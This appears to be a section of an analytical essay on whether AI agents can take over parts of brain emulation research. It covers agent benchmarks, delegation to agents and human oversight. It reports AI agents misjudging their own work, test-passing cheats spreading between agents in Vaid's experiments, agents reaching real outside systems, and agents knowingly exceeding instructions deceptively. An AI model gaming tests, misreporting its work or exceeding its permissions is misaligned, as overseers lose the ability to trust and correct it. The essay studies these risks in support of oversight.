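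In one case, Codex wrote code to turn pictures of flies upright, but a bug left them visibly crooked. Codex noticed the poor alignment and blamed the flies' wings. It changed a different part of the code, judged the resulting picture acceptable although it was no better, and trained a network on the crooked images. In another case, Claude Code correctly suspected that its software was confusing heads with tails, but misread the pictures it had made to test the idea.

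Repeated attempts did not help much when the agents had to judge their own work by eye. Of the eight body-tracking trials that produced more than one version of the program, six ended with a version worse than an earlier one, including four that ended with a version worse than the first.

The agents did much better when they had labelled examples and a numerical measure to improve. In every such trial with more than one version, the agent improved on its first version, and in nine of 11 the last version was the best. Claude Code's average score for body points corresponds to errors about 9% larger than the expert's, and some submissions matched or beat the expert. The agents did poorly at this stage until the team added the measure and a target to the instructions.

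A Google system works entirely by improving a score. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe how it takes a problem, some data and a way to score answers. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites one of the programs produced so far. To choose which one, the system gives each program a priority of

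R + (1/n) × √N / (1 + V).

R is the program's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and n is the number of programs so far. V is the number of visits to the program, including later visits to versions descended from it, and N is the sum of V over all programs. Suppose there are 100 programs and N is 400. A program with a rank of 0.92 and nine visits has a priority of 0.94. One with a rank of 0.85 and a single visit has a priority of 0.95, so the system tries the less explored program next. It can therefore return to an old idea when the one it has been developing stops improving.

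One of the Google system's successes was in integrating data from different laboratories that measure gene activity in single cells. Their results differ partly because of their equipment and procedures, and software has to remove those differences without erasing real ones between cells. Biologists had already agreed on 13 measures of how well a method does this. The system produced 40 methods that scored higher than every published method on the public leaderboard, and the best improved on the previous leader by 14%. The team had developed the methods on a separate dataset, which makes it less likely that the methods merely fitted the test.

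The system also reached expert level at predicting the activity of more than 70,000 neurons across a zebrafish brain. This task is closer to brain emulation, but the score measures only predictive accuracy. A program could predict activity well without reproducing the brain's internal causes, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation. Aygün and colleagues distinguish between improving a predictive model and discovering how something works.

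### What newer models have changed

Newer models have overtaken both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the June results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Rerunning the fly pipeline with newer models would be the best update. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer test, though it uses human brain scans. It evaluated 19 models on 56 analysis tasks, including 23 multi-step pipelines. Twelve tasks contained faulty data, such as corrupted images, which the agents had to report.

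Every model did each task with and without a protocol that listed the tools, steps and settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 with the protocol and 0.949 without it. The eight models with downloadable weights scored 0.38 lower on average without it. The strongest agents can now rebuild a standard analysis with little guidance, at least when they have established software and the outputs have reference answers.

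The agents were less reliable at deciding what the results meant. Zhong and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raw tables from a large study of Alzheimer's disease and 36 scientific claims to assess. For each claim, the agent chose the participants and the analysis, then labelled the claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined. The agents' code reproduced their reported numbers in every run, but each model agreed with the experts' conclusion in only 79 of 108 judgements (73%).

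All the disagreements were about whether the evidence was strong enough. In one group, six of 36 people had developed dementia, compared with two of 342 in another. The experts considered this enough to say that the first group declined faster, but GPT-6 Astra called the claim undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases. In every run, Opus 5.5 made the opposite mistake by accepting a weak link between a brain protein and mental decline. When the researchers redrew the participants at random, only 68% of the repeats supported the link.

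Some of these disagreements could be reasonable, because the right answer was itself an expert judgement. The models tended to err in different directions, with Opus 5.5 too certain in 18 of its 29 errors and GPT-6 Astra too cautious in 22 of its 29. They disagreed with each other on both example claims, so a laboratory running both could have sent those claims to a person. This partly answers the worry about shared blind spots in Drexler's model, as long as the checking services use different base models.

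### Agents that use existing tools

BrainPilot and NS-Copilot come closer to how a laboratory would use an agent, because they provide tools and methods that neuroscientists already have. In both systems, language models coordinate the work.

*BrainPilot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system released in July 2026. The user gives a goal to an agent that acts as the principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory. It divides the work among agents that search the literature, design the analysis, write and run code, and draft the report. These agents can consult 7,233 indexed books and papers and 72 guides to methods and software, including programs that sort spikes and track animals. Another agent, the Auditor, checks whether files from the session support the numbers and citations in the report.

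The team tested BrainPilot with several language models and compared it with Claude Code and Codex. BrainPilot did about as well as the other two on quality control and resampling of brain scans. None of the systems could reliably track neurons through recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, the task closest to brain emulation. The best score in 16 runs was 0.18, and four of BrainPilot's eight runs produced nothing that could earn a score.

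BrainPilot's library did not clearly help either. The team compared runs with and without it on their own benchmark. Of the 26 pairs with valid scores, the score was higher with the library in eight and lower in 14. The system cost less than its rivals on the first set of tasks, but with Claude Opus 4.8 it cost nearly six times as much as Claude Code on the second. Almost all of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

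In one case study, BrainPilot tested whether higher visual areas in the mouse brain respond later. A trial on three recordings showed the opposite trend and some implausibly slow responses. The system traced the problem to noisy neurons, added a rule to exclude unresponsive ones and ran the full analysis. This showed the expected trend, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The implausibly slow responses were a good reason to change the method. But a system that looks for errors only when a result contradicts its hypothesis will tend to confirm that hypothesis, and the Auditor would not catch this because it does not evaluate methods.

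People can answer the lead agent's questions, discuss the plan before it runs, and inspect a graph that links each claim to the steps behind it. Li, Gao and colleagues leave the user responsible for validating the analysis and conclusions.

NS-Copilot, released in September 2026, leaves less for people to do. According to *NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies recordings and a description of the task. A planning agent examines the data and ranks suitable models from a set of nine already trained by other groups, three for spikes and six for electrical recordings from the scalp. A coding agent converts the data to the format each model needs and scores the results. If no model reaches the target, a controlling agent decides whether to adjust the code or make a new plan. A final agent writes the report.

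This resembles Drexler's scheme for matching tasks to tools, except that NS-Copilot tries out the likely tools instead of relying on similarity scores. All nine models also have the same kind of interface, so each needs only one description of the data it accepts.

NS-Copilot had the best main score on all three of its tests, which covered Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and a mouse's choice between licking left and right. On the Alzheimer's test it averaged 57% over eight trials, compared with 51% for a single coding agent. On the mouse test it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by less than half a point, well within the variation between trials.

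Liu and colleagues also measured which parts of the system were responsible for its performance. Without the nine models, its first attempts scored slightly below the single coding agent on both disease tests. The controlling agent's revisions were no better than chance, since two rounds of changes in 48 runs improved 20 results and worsened 20. The system gained 3.8 points by keeping the best of the three rounds, a rule that cannot lower the score. The narrow tools therefore supplied most of the benefit, and the agents made them easier to use. Using agents this way could save a small field a lot of programming while leaving scientific decisions to researchers.

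*The AI Neuroscientist* (2026) reports a similar pattern in where tools help. An agent with a curated set of signal-processing programs scored 0.79 on six tasks, compared with 0.45 for a general Claude agent and 0.14 for a GPT one. Its advantage was largest in checking recording quality and detecting spikes. All three scored about 0.5 at locating brain structures, a task that depended on looking at images.

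### Longer tasks and the choice of experiments

Agents are improving quickly at long tasks in general tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In a November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research, METR gave horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

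Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, enough for the shorter stages of the fly pipeline. At the same rate of growth, the horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in about nine more months. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a 50% success rate is too low for a stage that later stages depend on. For a chain of seven stages to succeed half the time, each must succeed about 91% of the time (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.5).

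Agents are also getting better at choosing what to try. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. This is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments, the part of integration that looks hardest to automate.

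Models do less well when they must judge an idea without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. *TASTE* and *TasteVal* differ in several ways, including the models tested, but the difference that matters for brain emulation is that an agent in *TasteVal* could run an experiment and learn from the result. A team deciding how to stain a brain must commit to a method before it has any results, and the next brain may be months away.

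### Which joins a machine can check

The best evidence that agents can combine work on a large scale comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of agents took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups. The human-written version of that proof is about 15,000 pages long, which works out to about 625 pages a day.

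These projects had thousands of places where one piece of work depended on another, but a proof checker could test every one. Suppose one agent proves a minor result and another uses it in a larger argument. The result has an exact statement, and the checker accepts its proof only if each step follows from the rules. If the second agent applies the result to a case that the statement does not cover, the checker rejects that step. Neither agent has to trust the other or understand the other's work. People still have to check that the definitions and the final theorem express what was intended, but they do not have to read the steps in between.

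Brain emulation has few joins like this. Software can test part of most of them, and leaves open the part that requires a measurement or a judgement:

| Join | What software can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned images to segmentation | Missing sections; neighbouring images that do not line up | Whether the tracing can tolerate the remaining misalignment |
| Segmentation to connectome | Whether each synapse has one sending and one receiving cell | Whether they are the right cells |
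| Recordings to connectome | Whether two recorded cells share a traced partner; agreement with experts' matches | Whether a match is right where experts have made none |
| Connectome to neuron behaviour | Conflicts between transmitter labels | Which label is right; connections the map does not record |
| Neuron settings to running model | Units and permitted ranges; how far the output moves after a 1% change | How much movement is acceptable |
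| Running model to behaviour | Whether the model meets criteria written beforehand | Whether it does so for the right reason |
| Results to next experiment | Budget, equipment and permitted procedures | Which experiment would teach the most |

Agents could already take over much of the checking in the middle column, especially where it involves converting files and applying fixed rules. They could also turn some open questions into measurements. For example, an agent could rerun the fly compass networks with many levels of synapse error and plot how quickly each one loses its heading. A scientist would then only have to decide how much loss is acceptable.

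Where there is no fixed rule, a team can often check a random sample, but this gives much weaker assurance than a proof. If a proofreader examines 300 random synapses and finds no mistakes, the team can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The MICrONS block has 523 million synapses, so a rate just under 1% would mean about five million errors, and these might be concentrated in the circuit someone wants to model.

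A score based on recordings would be more useful if it tested the whole chain. A team could build a model from part of an animal's data and score it on how well it predicts the way the rest of the brain responds when a laser activates particular neurons. An agent could then use that score to improve every stage. The researchers would need to hide some experiments from the agent, because agents can learn to pass a check without doing the work and can pick up such tricks from one another. The test would also need recordings and a wiring map from the same brain, and such paired data are scarce.

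Writing good checks takes expert time too. Horstmann and colleagues revised their instructions and tests repeatedly, and found it valuable to have two independent reviewers check them. But a laboratory can reuse a check thousands of times, whereas a scientist who judges every result personally has to start again with each one. In a field with fewer than 500 specialists, the most valuable way to divide the work may be for agents to build and join whatever the checks cover, while the specialists work on the joins that don't have checks yet.

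## Whether research programs hand decisions to agents under pressure

Specialists can keep working on the joins that lack checks only if their program leaves the decisions about those joins to them. A director who is behind schedule or short of staff may prefer to let an agent decide. In that case, how much control the program gives up depends on the kind of decision.

### Four steps of delegation

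Running a tool means applying it to data someone has chosen, for example to trace the neurons in one set of images. Chaining tools means deciding which tools to use, and in what order, to answer a fixed question. Choosing the next experiment means deciding what to measure. Setting goals and budgets means deciding what the research program is for, what it may spend and when it should stop.

A program can delegate these in any order. The laser software that Wagenmaker and colleagues built, for example, chooses experiments but cannot chain tools.

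Human approval adds the most delay where decisions are most frequent. Suppose a program needs 1,000 tool runs, 100 chains of tools, ten experiments and one budget, and each approval takes a day. Done one after another, the approvals take 1,111 days. Letting software run and chain tools without approval removes 1,100 of those days, so people could still choose every experiment with little delay. If scientists instead need a month to choose each experiment, the ten choices take about 300 days while the budget still takes one, and the director has a reason to delegate the choice of experiments.

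### What people have handed over so far

Laboratories can let a tool run without approval when they know roughly how often it makes mistakes. When Huang and colleagues let Autoproof attach small fragments unchecked, they decided how much error to accept and left the individual joins to the software.

BrainPilot also takes over the chaining. Before choosing a method, its agents must search a library of written methods and follow one if it matches. The Auditor then checks the finished draft. Li and colleagues, who built the system, added these controls because agents can invent claims and drift from the task. They also note that many laboratory procedures and rules of thumb never appear in the published papers that language models learn from. Yet they say the Auditor relieves the user of the burden of verification, so the agents take over some of the checking as well as the work.

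AI systems already choose experiments in fields where robots can carry them out. Li and colleagues note that in some chemistry laboratories, AI plans a synthesis and robots perform it from start to finish. One of BrainPilot's agents designs controls, samples and step-by-step protocols, but the system works in software, so people still decide whether to commit animals or equipment to a protocol.

People also set BrainPilot's goals. AI companies may delegate more than neuroscientists do, since they build the agents and use them in their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at one of them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the best evidence about delegation is therefore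 private. The redactions support Drexler's critics on one point, since they show that a leading company worries about what its rivals could learn from its use of AI in research.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, gives some idea of how large the incentive to delegate could be. It uses an economic model to compare two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI agents can replace them, and firms can create more agents by buying more computing power.

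Tool World's output Y depends on capital K, technology A and human workers L:

Y = K^α (A × L)^(1 − α).

Agent World adds N agents, each of which does the work of ω people:

Y = K^α (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α).

Sytsma set α at 0.35 and varied ω between 1 and 10. With one agent per worker and ω at 1, labour doubles and output immediately rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 1.57. The agents also do research, which raises A.

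Across 1,000 simulations, Agent World grew by an average of 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme simulations pull that average up. Agent World's median growth rate was 4.6%, and at that rate its economy would be only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grew faster because agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

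In the model, economies also gained little when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and gained most when the share reached 90%. If the same were true of brain emulation, a program that delegated only a little would get almost none of the benefit. However, new ideas in the model depend on the number and efficiency of researchers, with no separate limit on experiments. Sytsma acknowledges that real-world experiments could slow even superintelligent researchers. In brain emulation, for example, adding researchers would not make lab-grown neurons mature faster.

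The difference between the two economies follows largely from how Sytsma defined them. He assumes that human population growth holds back Tool World, while Agent World's agents are safe and its economy adjusts to them smoothly. He presents the two as extremes, not predictions, and leaves out competition between countries. Even within the model, safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of economic output, depending on society's attitude to risk, would justify staying in Tool World until 2045.

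A research program also has different incentives from a whole economy. If an emulation leads to new treatments, most of the benefit goes to patients and companies elsewhere, but a laboratory that ruins a brain through a bad decision bears much of the loss itself. That could make its director more cautious than the model implies. A startup that needs results before its money runs out might be less cautious.

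### Whether a human check still works

Keeping a person in charge is worth the delay only if that person improves the decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. It also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on those that involved creating something.

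A reviewer who reduces one agent's mistakes can increase the total when reviewing a more accurate agent. Suppose a scientist catches 60% of an agent's mistakes but also overrules 10% of its correct decisions. If the agent makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the scientist corrects 180 and adds 70, so the total falls from 300 to 190. If a better agent makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the scientist corrects 30 and adds 95, so the total rises from 50 to 115.

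The program may still have reason to keep the scientist once the agent improves. With the better agent, the scientist objects to 125 decisions. If an objection only pauses the work while someone gathers more evidence, and the evidence settles each case correctly, 20 mistakes remain instead of 50. Pausing is too slow for choosing laser stimulations but makes sense before cutting up a brain.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023 and tested people on separate tasks, not on plans that an agent carries out over weeks. Such agents also produce far more material than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of AI activity for signs of unexpected internet access. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per record, a person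 would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

An earlier, smaller search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records and missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling records to share with METR. The outside review helped even though nobody could read everything, because preparing for it led the company to re-examine its own search.

### A conference that requires authors to explain their papers

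Theoretical computer science is under more pressure from AI than brain research is, because software can do nearly all of the field's work. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that conference-quality work done almost entirely by AI is becoming more frequent. The public list of submissions to the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, has 1,665 entries, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years.

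STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. After long debates, the 99-member program committee voted to require every submission to include a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the result, its importance and the main ideas of the proof. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk and should be visible. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. STOC also requires every listed author to be human and allows each person at most five submissions.

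STOC's rules do not limit how much of the research AI does, as long as authors disclose any substantial use. For the 2026 conference, STOC offered authors optional AI reviews and did not share them with the committee. For 2027, committee members may use language models but remain responsible for the decisions. STOC has let AI do more of the work while asking people to show more understanding of it. This is a counterexample to the idea that people give up a role as soon as AI can do the work.

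The videos may prove a weak check because reviewers do not have to watch them. Watching all 1,665 once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each committee member. STOC may also drop the policies, which it calls experiments.

The video rule applies to everyone who submits, so no author falls behind a rival by obeying it. A single laboratory cannot get this advantage from a rule of its own. A funder of brain emulation could similarly require a scientist to explain the staining plan before each scan that would destroy a brain.

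### Permissions and the length of plans

An agent that runs a tracing program only needs permission to read one set of images and write a new file. If it chains tools, it also needs to run code and access several datasets. An agent that chooses experiments may need access to microscopes and animals, and one that controls the budget also needs authority over purchases and contracts. The same mistaken judgement can do more damage at each step.

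People can also grant permissions by accident. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, agents were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty test setup connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real outside systems.

Other agents have knowingly exceeded their instructions. METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It rated incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal deployment that nobody had approved. A laboratory can limit the damage by giving an agent copies of its data rather than the originals, and by having people unlock the equipment for each approved protocol.

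Longer plans delay the discovery of mistakes. A proofreader can check a proposed join within minutes, but a staining plan may look sound until modellers need a molecule it left out a year later. By then, the agent may have ordered equipment and scheduled further scans based on the same assumption. Fixed review dates help only if there is evidence to review, so a program would have to schedule small tests, such as staining one block and building a model from it, before committing the whole brain to the plan.

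### Control over other agents

An agent that sets goals or runs a large project will usually direct other agents, like the overseer Ngo describes. The agents' mistakes may then no longer be independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

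Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Its instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and only 7% of agents that worked alone cheated in this way. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of one another's earlier work, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

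Rejecting cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, and that the code also shows other agents a working method, which they can still see after a rejection removes the permission.

Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

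Vaid also gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This supports bounded tasks, because starting the next assignment with a new agent removed most of the effect of the earlier cheat.

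In brain emulation, a faulty test might require a behaviour that the model can't produce because the connectome lacks an electrical synapse. An agent could pass by changing the sign of unrelated synapses until the behaviour appears. If that model is accepted into the shared record, agents working on other circuits could learn the same trick. A program could reduce the risk by keeping rejected models out of the record agents see and giving agents an easy way to report a bad test.

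The figures probably overstate how often this would happen in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a research program should test, in its own setting, the agents it plans to use.

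### How far METR's reassurance extends

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion is right, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

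The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it published no objection and made no redactions.

The reassurance would not cover a general agent that could save decades by running a brain emulation program. Such an agent would have to plan over years, direct laboratories and other agents, and choose experiments at least as well as specialists do. It would therefore have many of the capabilities whose absence makes today's models fairly safe. The agent would not necessarily be dangerous, but trust in it would have to rest on its alignment and the program's safeguards, where METR found the present evidence weakest.

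The reassurance may also not hold for long. At the growth rate METR reported, models' time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so a program might not notice when an argument from limited capability stops applying. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its own risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

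AI could save many years even if no single system had all these abilities, for instance through better narrow tools. A program could also give a capable agent a series of short assignments, each chosen by people. METR's reassurance applies more to that arrangement than to an agent with ten years of authority, but the agent's ability would still matter if it got around its limits.

### Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

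The handovers that researchers have described in public differ in whether the system is a general agent, but in each one people set the goal:

| Handover | General agent? | Limit that people set |
|---|---|---|
| Autoproof attaches fragments without approval | No | One dataset and an accepted error rate |
| Software chooses laser stimulations | No | One experiment and one type of model |
| BrainPilot chains tools and writes a report | Yes | The user's research question |
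| Opus 5.5 chooses experiments in *TasteVal* | Yes | Eight set research problems |
| Dozens of agents write a computer-checked proof | Yes | One theorem |
| STOC authors use AI to find and write proofs | Often | Human authors, who must explain the result |

General agents now use tools in sequence and choose some experiments, as Drexler's critics expected. No agent in these examples has an open-ended goal or the authority to set its own budget, so their tasks all remain bounded. The examples are mostly systems that researchers built to publish or test, and a company that had delegated its research strategy to an agent might not announce it.

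The limits in the table describe assignments, but an agent can go beyond its assignment. The agents in Anthropic's incidents also had bounded tasks, and they still reached systems that belonged to other people. A brain emulation program therefore has to set a written goal and an end date, and also enforce the limits by restricting the agent's access to money, equipment and other agents.
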